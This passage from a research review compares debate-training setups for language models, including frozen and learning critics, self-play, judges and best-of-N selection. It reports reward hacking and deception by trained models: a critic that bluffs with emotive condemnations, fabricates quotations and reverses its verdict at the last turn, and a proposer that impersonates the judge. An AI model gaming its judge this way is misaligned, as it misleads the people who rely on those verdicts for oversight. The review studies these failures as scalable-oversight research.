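In the training curves for Qwen3-4B, the gap appeared at different times in different tasks. In WebShop, the run with the frozen adviser did well early on, but its progress slowed and the run with the learning adviser overtook it. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the learning adviser's advantage over training without an adviser appeared mainly in the middle and late stages. In DeepSearch, the run with the learning adviser improved steeply from the start. Li and colleagues think this is because DeepSearch requires answers in a strict format,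 and the adviser could quickly learn to correct formatting mistakes.

Li and colleagues argue that freezing the adviser hurts because the agent's mistakes change during training, which makes the adviser outdated. They checked this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose failed attempts from early, middle and late checkpoints. The common causes of failure shifted in all four environments. But in SciWorld, where freezing did the most damage, early and late failures overlapped more than they did in WebShop or DeepSearch. The frozen adviser also seems to have kept its starting weights, so it had never learned to give useful advice. In SciWorld, Qwen3-4B scored only 4.5 before training, which suggests it had little useful advice to give. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the harm of outdated advice from the harm of an untrained adviser.

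Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, come closer to separating these effects because they include an adviser that was trained and then frozen. They trained Qwen3-8B on creative writing, where no checker can determine whether a text is good. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, acted as judge and rewarded the adviser for finding a real weakness that the writer then fixed by following the advice. The writer learned to prefer revisions that the judge rated above the original drafts.

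| Adviser used to train the writer | Writer's score on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None (writer before training) | 72.33 |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted and never trained | 75.41 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained and then frozen | 75.96 |
| Qwen3-8B, updated in each of three rounds | 76.72 |

The gain was 3.63 points with the adviser that was trained and then frozen, and 4.39 points with the updated one. Updating the adviser may not account for the whole 0.76-point difference, because that version also trained the writer on fresh drafts in each round, while the frozen version used only drafts from the original writer. Human readers preferred the writer trained with the updated adviser on 36 of 50 prompts and the one trained with the frozen adviser on 5, with most of the rest tied.

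Kim and colleagues also found that advice works best when the adviser has trained with the model that will use it. Advisers of the same size that had trained with Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-8B's score to only 74.62 and 75.08, respectively. Freezing a debate critic does less harm in this respect, because the judge it must convince is usually fixed too. Its way of explaining errors should therefore work as well at the end of the run as at the start.

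### Training on saved solutions

In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case in which fixed material worked better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems and to judge whether solutions were correct. An automatic check against the known answers gave a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0.7 for a correct verdict. They compared training the model to judge static solutions, which were sampled before training and never changed, with training it to judge dynamic solutions, which came from the current model. They therefore fixed a set of texts rather than a partner's weights.

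When the model trained on both tasks, dynamic solutions made it better at solving problems and at judging solutions. When it trained only on judging, static solutions worked much better. With dynamic solutions in that case, the model began to write wrong answers and label every solution wrong, which earned full reward without any checking.

Gradual drift seems a more likely explanation for the model's wrong answers than the deliberate failure Yang and colleagues describe, because only the verdicts produced updates in these runs, so the training never directly rewarded a solution for being wrong. Early in the joint runs, only about 10% of the model's solutions were correct. At that rate, a model that judged every solution wrong would be right about 90% of the time, unless the trainer balanced the examples. Learning that habit could damage the model's ability to solve problems, since both tasks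 use the same weights, and each further wrong solution would make the habit more accurate. Joint training counteracts this by rewarding correct solutions.

In ordinary propose-and-critique debate, the proposer loses reward when it writes solutions that are easy to reject, so it shouldn't benefit from this shortcut. The risk returns if the roles share weights and the trainer updates only the critic for a while. During that phase, nothing rewards the model for good solutions, so the trainer should take solutions from a saved copy of the proposer.

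### What carries over to debate

Wu and colleagues saw a fixed critic get worse at finding errors in both biographies and programs as the other model learned. This is the finding most likely to apply to debate, since it held in both domains and does not depend on an external validator. A frozen debate critic would probably also find fewer of the remaining errors over time. How much this lowers proposal accuracy depends on how many of the missed errors the judge catches.

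The benefit of a learning critic is less certain to carry over to debate. In Wu and colleagues' biography runs, about 60% of the learning critic's accusations were still false late in training. The validator rejected them, so the generator was not penalized for them. A debate judge would believe some of them, which would reward the critic for the kind of baseless attack described earlier. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that the adviser in their system could learn to exploit scoring errors. The run with random verdicts shows how much the training depends on accurate ones, because the generator ended up slightly worse than before training even with a learning critic.

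Kim and colleagues' experiment is closer to debate in this respect because a language model judged the writing. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample of the revisions, and it picked the same best revision as the original judge for 89.5% of prompts. This suggests the reward didn't depend heavily on one judge's quirks, although the two models could share biases. Their adviser also had less incentive to mislead the judge than a debate critic does, because it was rewarded for improving the text rather than for getting it rejected.

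The harm frozen advisers caused in SciWorld is less relevant to debate. In SciWorld, the agent read the advice before trying again, so bad advice could directly worsen its next attempt. In debate, the proposer commits to an answer before the critic responds, so a poor critique can distort the reward for that answer but can't mislead the proposer while it is solving the problem.

These experiments also provide little evidence about critics that are trained before being frozen. Wu and colleagues' frozen critic, and apparently Li and colleagues' frozen adviser, kept their starting weights, and Liu and colleagues used off-the-shelf models as fixed opponents. Only Kim and colleagues trained the second model before freezing it, and freezing it then did relatively little harm. Debate researchers could do the same by training a critic against the starting proposer, freezing it and then training the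 proposer, though the proposer could still exploit any errors the critic missed.

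## Debate training runs in which the opponent also learns

Researchers use "self-play" for several arrangements. In most published debate-training runs, the opponent is the current model at every update, but in one run, from a paper with "self-play" in its title, the opponent's speeches come from older snapshots of the model. In the two oldest runs, researchers assigned the debaters' answers, so those runs measure judge accuracy but not proposal accuracy.

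### Debaters that never read each other

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a progress update on debate training with models based on Claude 2. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and each question was reduced to two options. The debater could read the passage and wrote one argument for each option. The judge saw only the question, the options and the two arguments, in which a program had marked the quotations that appeared in the passage.

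The current model wrote both arguments and learned from both, so the opponent was live at every update. Let z(A) and z(B) be the judge's logits for the two options, the raw scores that a language model turns into probabilities. Leaving aside an optional bonus for general quality, the rewards were

reward for the argument for A = z(A) − z(B)

reward for the argument for B = z(B) − z(A)

The debaters did not reply to each other's arguments. Anthropic left replies out because its earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. The opponent could therefore affect learning only through the judge. Suppose the judge weighs each argument separately, so that the first debater's reward is f(a) − g(b), where a is its own argument and b is its opponent's. The same a then earns the highest reward whatever b is, so freezing the opponent would change nothing. In this format,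 a live opponent matters only if one argument changes how the judge reads the other.

Anthropic's tests before training suggest that this effect was small. The company tried best-of-N, sampling several arguments and keeping the one that most convinced the judge. In place of a real opposing argument, it used a one-line placeholder that stated the other answer. Choosing arguments against this placeholder worked quite well.

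Reinforcement learning made the debater more persuasive, and later snapshots beat earlier ones. In a second version, Anthropic also trained the judge, using the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed near 67%. These figures average over debaters of all strengths, so they reflect the judge's training. Anthropic found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. Debate training depends on that link because it improves the debaters.

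### Preference training on saved debates

A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael did find the link in a similar setting. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the harder QuALITY questions. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts and then kept it fixed. Each debater gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

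They used a variant of direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of speeches that defend the same answer. To produce the pairs, one of the debaters writes two versions of every speech, and the debate branches at each. Two turns give four endings. The reward r of a speech is the judge's average confidence in its side over the endings that follow from it. For two speeches y₀ and y₁, the model should then prefer y₀ with probability

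P(y₀ over y₁) = σ(7 × (r(y₀) − r(y₁)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the judge's confidence averages 0.7 after one speech and 0.5 after the other, the target is 80%. With the settings that Arnesen and colleagues chose, a model that fits this target exactly makes the better speech about 16 times more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was in the reference model.

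Arnesen and colleagues trained their debater in two rounds. In the first, the starting model, which had already learned from transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates, played both sides and produced 7,512 pairs. In the second, the model trained on those pairs played both sides and produced 7,512 more. The researchers then trained the final model on the two sets mixed together, beginning again from the starting model.

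The opponent was frozen within each round because it had written all its speeches before any weights changed. The final model learned from equal numbers of pairs against two snapshots, which is closer to fictitious play with a pool of two than to live self-play. The learner's own speeches also came from those snapshots, so it could not try a new line of argument and be rewarded for it. This gave it less opportunity to exploit its frozen opponent than ordinary reinforcement learning would have.

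The final model beat the starting model in 82.5% of debates. Judges were also 4 percentage points more accurate when the final model debated itself than when the starting model did, although the debaters never received a reward for the judge being right.

For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant, a model that argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. Training raised the rate at which it persuaded the judge from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. They tested the consultant in three ways. Single consultancy shows the judge a case for one answer. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's verdicts on two separate cases, one for each answer, and double consultancy shows the judge both cases together. The table shows judge accuracy averaged over all training snapshots. It also splits the questions by whether the starting debate model would have chosen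 to defend the correct answer.

| Format | All questions | Model would choose correctly | Model would choose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy comes from the judge hearing both sides. Debate beats double consultancy by only 2 points, nearly all on questions the starting model would have got wrong. Arnesen and colleagues also trained debaters for a single turn, which leaves no room for replies, and judges were just as accurate. Refutation, the mechanism Irving and colleagues relied on, seems to have contributed little.

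Having an opponent appeared to change what the models learned. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting model. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, a barely significant result, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debaters' win rates under the original judge and an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who had probably learned what persuaded one particular judge. The debaters' opponent was frozen within each round, so a debater can learn useful habits without a live one.

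### A critic that learns to bluff

In the propose-and-critique runs of 2026, the proposer chose its own answer. Kenton and colleagues discuss one such run as concurrent work. The run trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. It was live self-play because the current model played both roles and learned from both. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the short format the critic spoke once, and in the long format the proposer replied to the critique before the critic spoke a final time.

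Proposal accuracy rose in both formats, ending above a baseline with no critic and below a run that used the true answers as its reward. Meanwhile, the judge rejected correct answers more and more often, and in the long format its verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. In the long format, it also learned to approve the solution in its first turn and condemn it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

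This resembles the earlier invented game with a partly resistant judge, in which baseless attacks ruin the judge's accuracy but still hurt wrong answers more than correct ones. The proposer presumably kept improving because correct solutions survived the attacks slightly more often than wrong ones. In a second set of runs, Qwen3-30B-A3B served as its own judge. The critic learned to bluff more slowly, and the accuracy curves for debate, the baseline and training on true answers were no longer clearly separate. That judge was almost always right at the start, so a critic could add little.

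The evidence is thin because each curve comes from a single random seed and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline's. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model had already largely mastered MATH, and they think this is why the researchers weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, somewhat over 500 words. Some of the gain in accuracy could therefore come from the model learning to reason briefly, which would happen with any reward that loosely tracks correctness.

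Mastery of the task may also have encouraged the bluffing. When nearly every solution is correct, a critic that reports only real errors almost never wins, and spurious critiques become the main source of reward. Harder problems would give the critic more reason to look for real mistakes.

### The largest comparison

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models. Their debaters shared the weights of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and each always debated the current version of the other. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

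They compared debate with a single-player baseline, in which the judge reads the solution without any critique, and with training on the true answers.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers:

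(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

This share is a ratio of two small differences, and its upper reference point comes from one run. If the true peak for debate were at the lower end of its interval, the share would be about 23%.

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's at 99.87%, but they warn that this figure is overconfident. Their calculation treats every solution as an independent trial, although they sampled several solutions per problem, and solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. They also pooled the runs within each group. The three baseline runs differ in their random seeds, while three of the four debate runs differ in the critic's word limit and the fourth uses a different prompt. A real difference of about 2 points is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the probability suggests.

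They consider it more important that debate kept its accuracy after the peak, while the baseline lost it. A developer who lacks the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so cannot stop training at that point.

### How the judge held up

To measure how well the judge separates right from wrong, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. Let FP be the number of wrong answers it accepts and TN the number it rejects. Then

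MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. An invented example with 70 correct and 30 wrong answers shows why this measure is useful.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposer exploits the judge | 63 | 9 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
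| Afterwards | 69 | 27 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

Afterwards, the judge accepts almost every answer. Its accuracy is still fairly high because most answers are correct, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) shows that its verdicts depend little on whether an answer is correct.

In the baseline runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily as the reward rose. The proposer had learned to write commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and grew superficial. Under debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. The proposer still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the baseline's other tricks.

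Part of this stability could come from slower learning, since debate used a lower learning rate and gave the proposer only part of each batch. A proposer that changes less per step will take more steps to discover how to fool the judge. The baseline runs varied only the random seed, so they don't measure the size of this effect. Slower learning is probably not the whole explanation, since the debate proposer reached a higher peak at around 40% of the run and then stayed level. By then it had learned a good deal of mathematics but had not learned to impersonate the judge.

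Experiments with a weaker judge support the same conclusion. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. The MCC was most stable when the proposer could rebut the critique, less stable with a critique alone and least stable with no critic. With the rebuttal, proposal accuracy nearly matched that reached with the full-strength judge and a single critique. Both debate formats trained two roles together, so the difference between them is hard to attribute to a second learner or to a slower schedule for two players.

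In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested live competition without criticism. They showed the judge two solutions by the current model and rewarded whichever one the judge preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the single-player baseline, because the judge favoured solutions for reasons other than correctness. Seeing two cases side by side had helped Arnesen and colleagues' judge, but their debaters always defended different answers. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may reach the same answer, in which case they differ only in presentation.

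### Word limits

The critic in these runs pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing, but it was not an honest checker. It also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. These complaints occasionally won it some votes but rarely a majority. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques in bold type and capital letters in which the critic demanded a verdict against a supposedly catastrophic flaw.

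Word limits curbed this behaviour. In the preliminary runs without the limits, the critic soon dominated and proposal accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues do not say exactly how the critic's success led to the collapse. If the critic wins every vote, the proposer gets no learning signal, but that would explain a plateau in accuracy better than a fall. Wrong answers may have begun to survive the critic's attacks better than correct ones, or the critic's updates may have damaged weights that the proposer also used.

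Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on the critique led to similar peak accuracy. They applied only to the visible critique, not to the critic's private reasoning. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy held. Training breaks down somewhere above that limit. A subtle error in a long proof may be hard to explain in 150 words, so the same limit could fail on harder tasks. Kenton and colleagues believe that without some restriction on the debaters, judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training.

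The critic can deceive a weaker judge in fewer words. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, even within the word limit. In one run, the proposer had instructions to give wrong answers, and the critic had instructions to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Training overrode the proposer's instructions, but the critic kept following its own. It fabricated errors and the judge kept believing it, yet peak proposal accuracy roughly matched that of debate with ordinary prompts. Like the run with the Llama judge, this run shows that a proposer can improve while its critic is misleading the judge.

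### A prover that hardly changed

Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed to stop dishonest debaters from hiding errors in complicated arguments. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover then challenges one of those probabilities as badly wrong, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim. When a claim is simple enough, an oracle checks it. Guan and Hou used larger language models as the oracle and QuALITY passages as the material.

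For a subclaim with probability p, the estimator's penalty was the Brier score

(y − p)²

where y is 1 if the oracle considers the subclaim true and 0 if not. An estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The estimator learned directly from the oracle's labels and earned nothing for defeating the prover, so only the prover had a competitive goal.

Each model had 1 billion parameters. The prover learned only at every fifth iteration, and by then the estimator had changed several times since the prover's last update. Training lasted at most 100 iterations, which limited the prover to about 20 updates.

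Very little changed in that time. The Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far its outputs had shifted, was almost flat. Guan and Hou got similar results with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations.

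Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not caused by small scale. In their view, the theory's incentives do not translate into something models can learn by gradient-based training. They also say the agents converge on degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

Guan and Hou's measurements do not support this. The prover's outputs barely changed, so it did not converge to any new strategy, and they say a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The likely contributors they list include the small models, the shallow debates and a lack of supervision for how the prover splits claims, all of which concern scale or implementation. The penalty that kept the prover close to its starting point may also have contributed.

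A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter run suggests a simpler explanation: models that cannot play the game at the start produce almost no useful reward to learn from. The trained prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator guessed close to 0.5 even though it could read the passage. Evidence for a structural problem would be a prover whose reward clearly rises while its answers become no more truthful. This experiment shows only that small models failed to begin learning within a small budget.

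### What a live opponent prevented and what it caused

The runs differ in who speaks last as well as in who the opponent is.

| Run | Opponent at each update | Last to speak | Exploitation of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Current model | Neither side | No clear evidence |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Snapshot, replaced once | Neither side | Signs of it in consultants |
| Qwen debaters, Llama judge | Current model | Critic | Severe, by the critic |
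| Kenton and colleagues, main runs | Current model | Critic | Limited, by the critic |
| Guan and Hou | Separate model, updated on a different schedule | Not applicable | Too little learning to tell |

Training the critic alongside the proposer helped most clearly by stopping the proposer from flattering or impersonating the judge. The main drawback was that the critic learned tricks of its own. These appeared in the runs where the critic always attacks and replies after reading the proposer's work, so it gets the whole benefit of an empty rhetorical device. In the symmetric formats, both debaters defend an answer and speak at the same time, so such a device helps both equally and its effect tends to cancel out.

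Giving the proposer the last word may help. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, a final rebuttal made a weakened judge more reliable but added nothing with the full-strength judge. In the long format with the Llama judge, by contrast, the critic spoke last and used that turn for its reversal. Those runs also differed from Kenton and colleagues' in models, problems and word limits, so the comparison is only suggestive.

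The judges probably explain much of the difference. Flash Lite could solve about two-thirds of the problems without help, so it had some basis for checking a critique. In the two pairings where *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no benefit from a critic, judges checked solutions much less often after seeing the critique and treated the critic's disagreement itself as evidence. A critic trained with such a judge learns that objections are rewarded whether or not they are true.

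Judges of similar ability can also react differently to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), already trained models argued assigned sides of scientific and technological questions. In one test, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, although the drop was not statistically significant. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. A trainer who chooses a judge only by its accuracy without debates could therefore pick one that debate makes less accurate.

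None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the critic's learning. Kenton and colleagues' main baseline has no critic, so debate's 2-point advantage combines the value of having a critic with the value of training it. They believe training the critic is essential, because their preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the baseline.

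## Debate experiments with a fixed opponent

### Frozen critics in training runs

Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential, and they support this with a single sentence in their paper. In it, they report that preliminary debate runs which allowed draws or used "frozen API critics" did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. They give no accuracy figures and don't say which models acted as critics or how many runs there were.

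An API critic is a separate model that the trainer calls through an API and controls only through its prompt. It is not an earlier snapshot of the proposer, so these runs don't show how training would go against the starting checkpoint or a pool of snapshots. A separate model might do better than a snapshot because it is less likely to share the proposer's blind spots. It might do worse if it is less capable or responds badly to a prompt written for another model.

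The runs also compare a frozen critic with no critic, which is different from comparing a frozen critic with a learning one. If a frozen critic added nothing, the reason could be its lack of training, but it could also be its prompt. Kenton and colleagues' learning critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it learned during training to ignore that instruction. A frozen critic with the same prompt would keep endorsing every wrong answer whose error it had missed, and the judge would probably accept more of those answers as a result. Kenton and colleagues don't say which prompt the frozen critics had.

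Kenton and colleagues also used a lower learning rate when both debaters were learning, which could matter. If the frozen-critic runs kept the higher rate and gave the proposer the whole batch, the proposer would have found ways to exploit the judge in fewer steps.

Kenton and colleagues hypothesise in their post about the work that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. The conclusion fits this broader hypothesis, because a frozen critic and a frozen judge together are a fixed source of reward. But the hypothesis came from runs without a critic, and a critic that checks for enough kinds of error can, in principle, stay frozen without doing harm. On its own, the sentence about API critics is weak evidence that training the critic is essential.

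### Selecting arguments instead of training

Researchers can study optimisation with less compute by using best-of-N, which generates N versions of a turn and keeps the best one, without changing the model's weights. A larger N means stronger optimisation, and researchers can apply best-of-N to one debater and not the other.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues used this method on QuALITY questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two debaters who could read the story defended opposing answers, which were assigned to them, for three rounds. A judge who couldn't read the story then picked an answer. For the main results, each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument, and GPT-4-Turbo was prompted to predict which one the judge would prefer. That version was used in the debate. GPT-4-Turbo couldn't see the story either.

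According to Arcadia Alignment, Khan and colleagues filled one debater's turn with a placeholder during this selection. The chosen argument was therefore the one that worked best on the judge against a blank opponent, although debaters could still read and answer what their opponent had said in earlier rounds.

| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
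| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection. Each debater later debated a copy of itself, and the judge's verdicts were more accurate when the debater had won more often in the tournament. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, lowered the judge's accuracy. So optimising for persuasion helped the judge as long as someone argued the other side, even though neither debater had been optimised against the other's arguments.

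This doesn't show that a weak, fixed opponent is enough, because in the matches that measured accuracy, both copies had received the same amount of selection. The choice of language model also accounted for much of the variation in persuasiveness, and selection accounted for less. Because the debaters were assigned sides, the experiment measured the judge's accuracy but could not measure whether debaters would choose better answers.

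### How nested best-of-N works

Arcadia Alignment designed a version of best-of-N that does measure proposal accuracy and in which each side responds to the other. For each question, they built a tree of possible debates:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution.
3. In the longer format, the proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
4. The judge reads each complete exchange and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

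They then select from the inside out, beginning with the last turn. Best-of-n draws n outputs from a pool, with replacement, and keeps the best. If the pool has N outputs ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the output with rank r is kept with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw outranks this output. The second subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below it. With a pool of 50 and n = 10, the best output is kept 18% of the time and one of the best five is kept 65% of the time. Because the formula gives these probabilities directly, the researchers can try any strength of selection on either side without generating more text.

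In the format without rebuttals, the formula first applies to the critiques of each solution, with strength m. The best critique is the one that leaves the solution with the lowest score. A solution's value is its average score across critiques, weighted by how likely each critique is to be selected. The formula then applies to the solutions, ranked by these values, with strength n. Proposal accuracy is the probability that the selected solution is correct. Rebuttals add one more selection, nested inside the other two, that favours the proposer.

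When m is 1, every critique is equally likely, so a solution's value is its average score over all 50 critiques. This average estimates R(q, x), the reward a proposer would receive in training against a frozen critic. As m grows, the value approaches the solution's score after the most damaging critique in the pool, which is the closest a finite sample can get to the "for every y" in debate's guarantees.

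An invented example with four critiques per solution shows when this makes a difference.

| | Scores after each critique | m = 1 | m = 2 | Very large m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

Only one of the four critiques exposes the wrong solution, so without selection (m = 1) the wrong solution stays slightly ahead. Even mild selection puts the correct one ahead. Optimising the critic improves accuracy only where it changes the order of the solutions, so if the correct solution had already been ahead at m = 1, selecting stronger critiques could have lowered both values without changing the choice.

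The method is expensive for one that involves no training. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debater model, which cost around $500, plus about $3 for judging.

### What optimising the critic added

Arcadia Alignment's main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters, with reasoning turned off, and the smaller open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), miniF2F-Lean (mathematical proofs that a computer can check) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about patterns in coloured grids). Arcadia kept only questions that Sonnet 4.6 had solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of its attempts, to leave room for improvement.

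With no critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, accuracy fell while the judge's approval rose, so even this limited selection was enough to exploit the judge.

Adding a prompted critic, without selecting among its critiques, mostly corrected this. On the programming problems and the proofs, it lowered the judge's approval and raised proposal accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Arcadia Alignment also tested the lone proposer with a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, so its benefit there did not come only from generating more text. On proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

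They then selected among the critiques with m = 10. In all three domains, proposal accuracy was about the same as with the unselected critic. Selecting among the rebuttals made no clear difference either. The results were similar across several debater models and judges, and on another 30 questions picked at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 solved only some of the time.

The averages don't show the differences between questions. Stronger critiques did raise accuracy on five of the ten programming problems, because the best ones gave a specific input on which the program failed. In one of these problems, a random walk starts at the centre of a star-shaped network and ends when it has visited every point. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps based on the one example in the problem statement. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, found that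 the formula seemed to fit them, and still insisted that it must be wrong. The judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic took the case of two points attached to the centre and claimed that the true average was 4 while the formula gave 6, and the judge's score fell to zero.

The true average is 5. The walk takes one step to the first point, one step back, and on average three more to reach the other point. The critic was right that the formula was wrong, but the judge had accepted a miscalculated counterexample. Such a judge could presumably also accept a miscalculated counterexample to a correct solution, and selecting critiques for their effect on the judge would favour these misleading critiques as well as those that reach the right verdict through a miscalculation.

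On another programming problem, optimising the critic lowered accuracy. The proposer's program was wrong, but the critic could not find an input that exposed the error. Even in its strongest critique, the critic offered a "concrete failing case", worked through it and found that the program gave the right answer.

A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post compares two ways to use extra critiques of a solution. Averaging the judge's scores over them, which gives a steadier estimate of how the solution fares against a typical critique, helped a lot. Picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. The fixed critic in these experiments therefore did well partly because it critiqued each solution 50 times.

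### Why a small benefit could have gone unnoticed

Arcadia Alignment say their method could miss a small benefit from optimising the critic, and they don't claim to have shown that optimising it is useless. If the proposer's solutions are only lightly selected, even a perfect critic can't improve the choice by much. If the critiques are only lightly selected, the order of the solutions barely changes. Stronger selection makes larger effects possible, but it puts most of the weight on a few samples, so the estimates become noisier. At m = 10, the weights are so uneven that 50 critiques count for about as much as ten equally weighted ones.

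On the programming problems, a stronger critic had an erratic or negative effect when there were no rebuttals. With rebuttals, stronger critics seemed to help slightly once the proposer was also strongly selected, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the effect was real. There were only ten questions, so a few could decide the average.

A better critic also had limited room to help, because accuracy with rebuttals was already near its ceiling on two of the three question sets. And selection may have been too weak for the proposer to find the fixed critic's weaknesses. As selection increased, some of the accuracy curves with a critic started to bend downwards, which Arcadia Alignment read as a possible early sign of exploitation. A learning critic would be most useful at higher levels of selection, which the experiment did not test.

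The lack of a private scratchpad for reasoning probably weakened the critics as well, because they had to start listing flaws before they had looked for any. A critic would often raise several objections and withdraw them before reaching a real error, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. Picking the best of 50 such critiques can't produce the critique that the model would have written after thinking.

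### When an untrained critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a prompted critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. The paper tested five pairs of debater and judge on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ or 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's answer. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer and nobody replies.

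The measure was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
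|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

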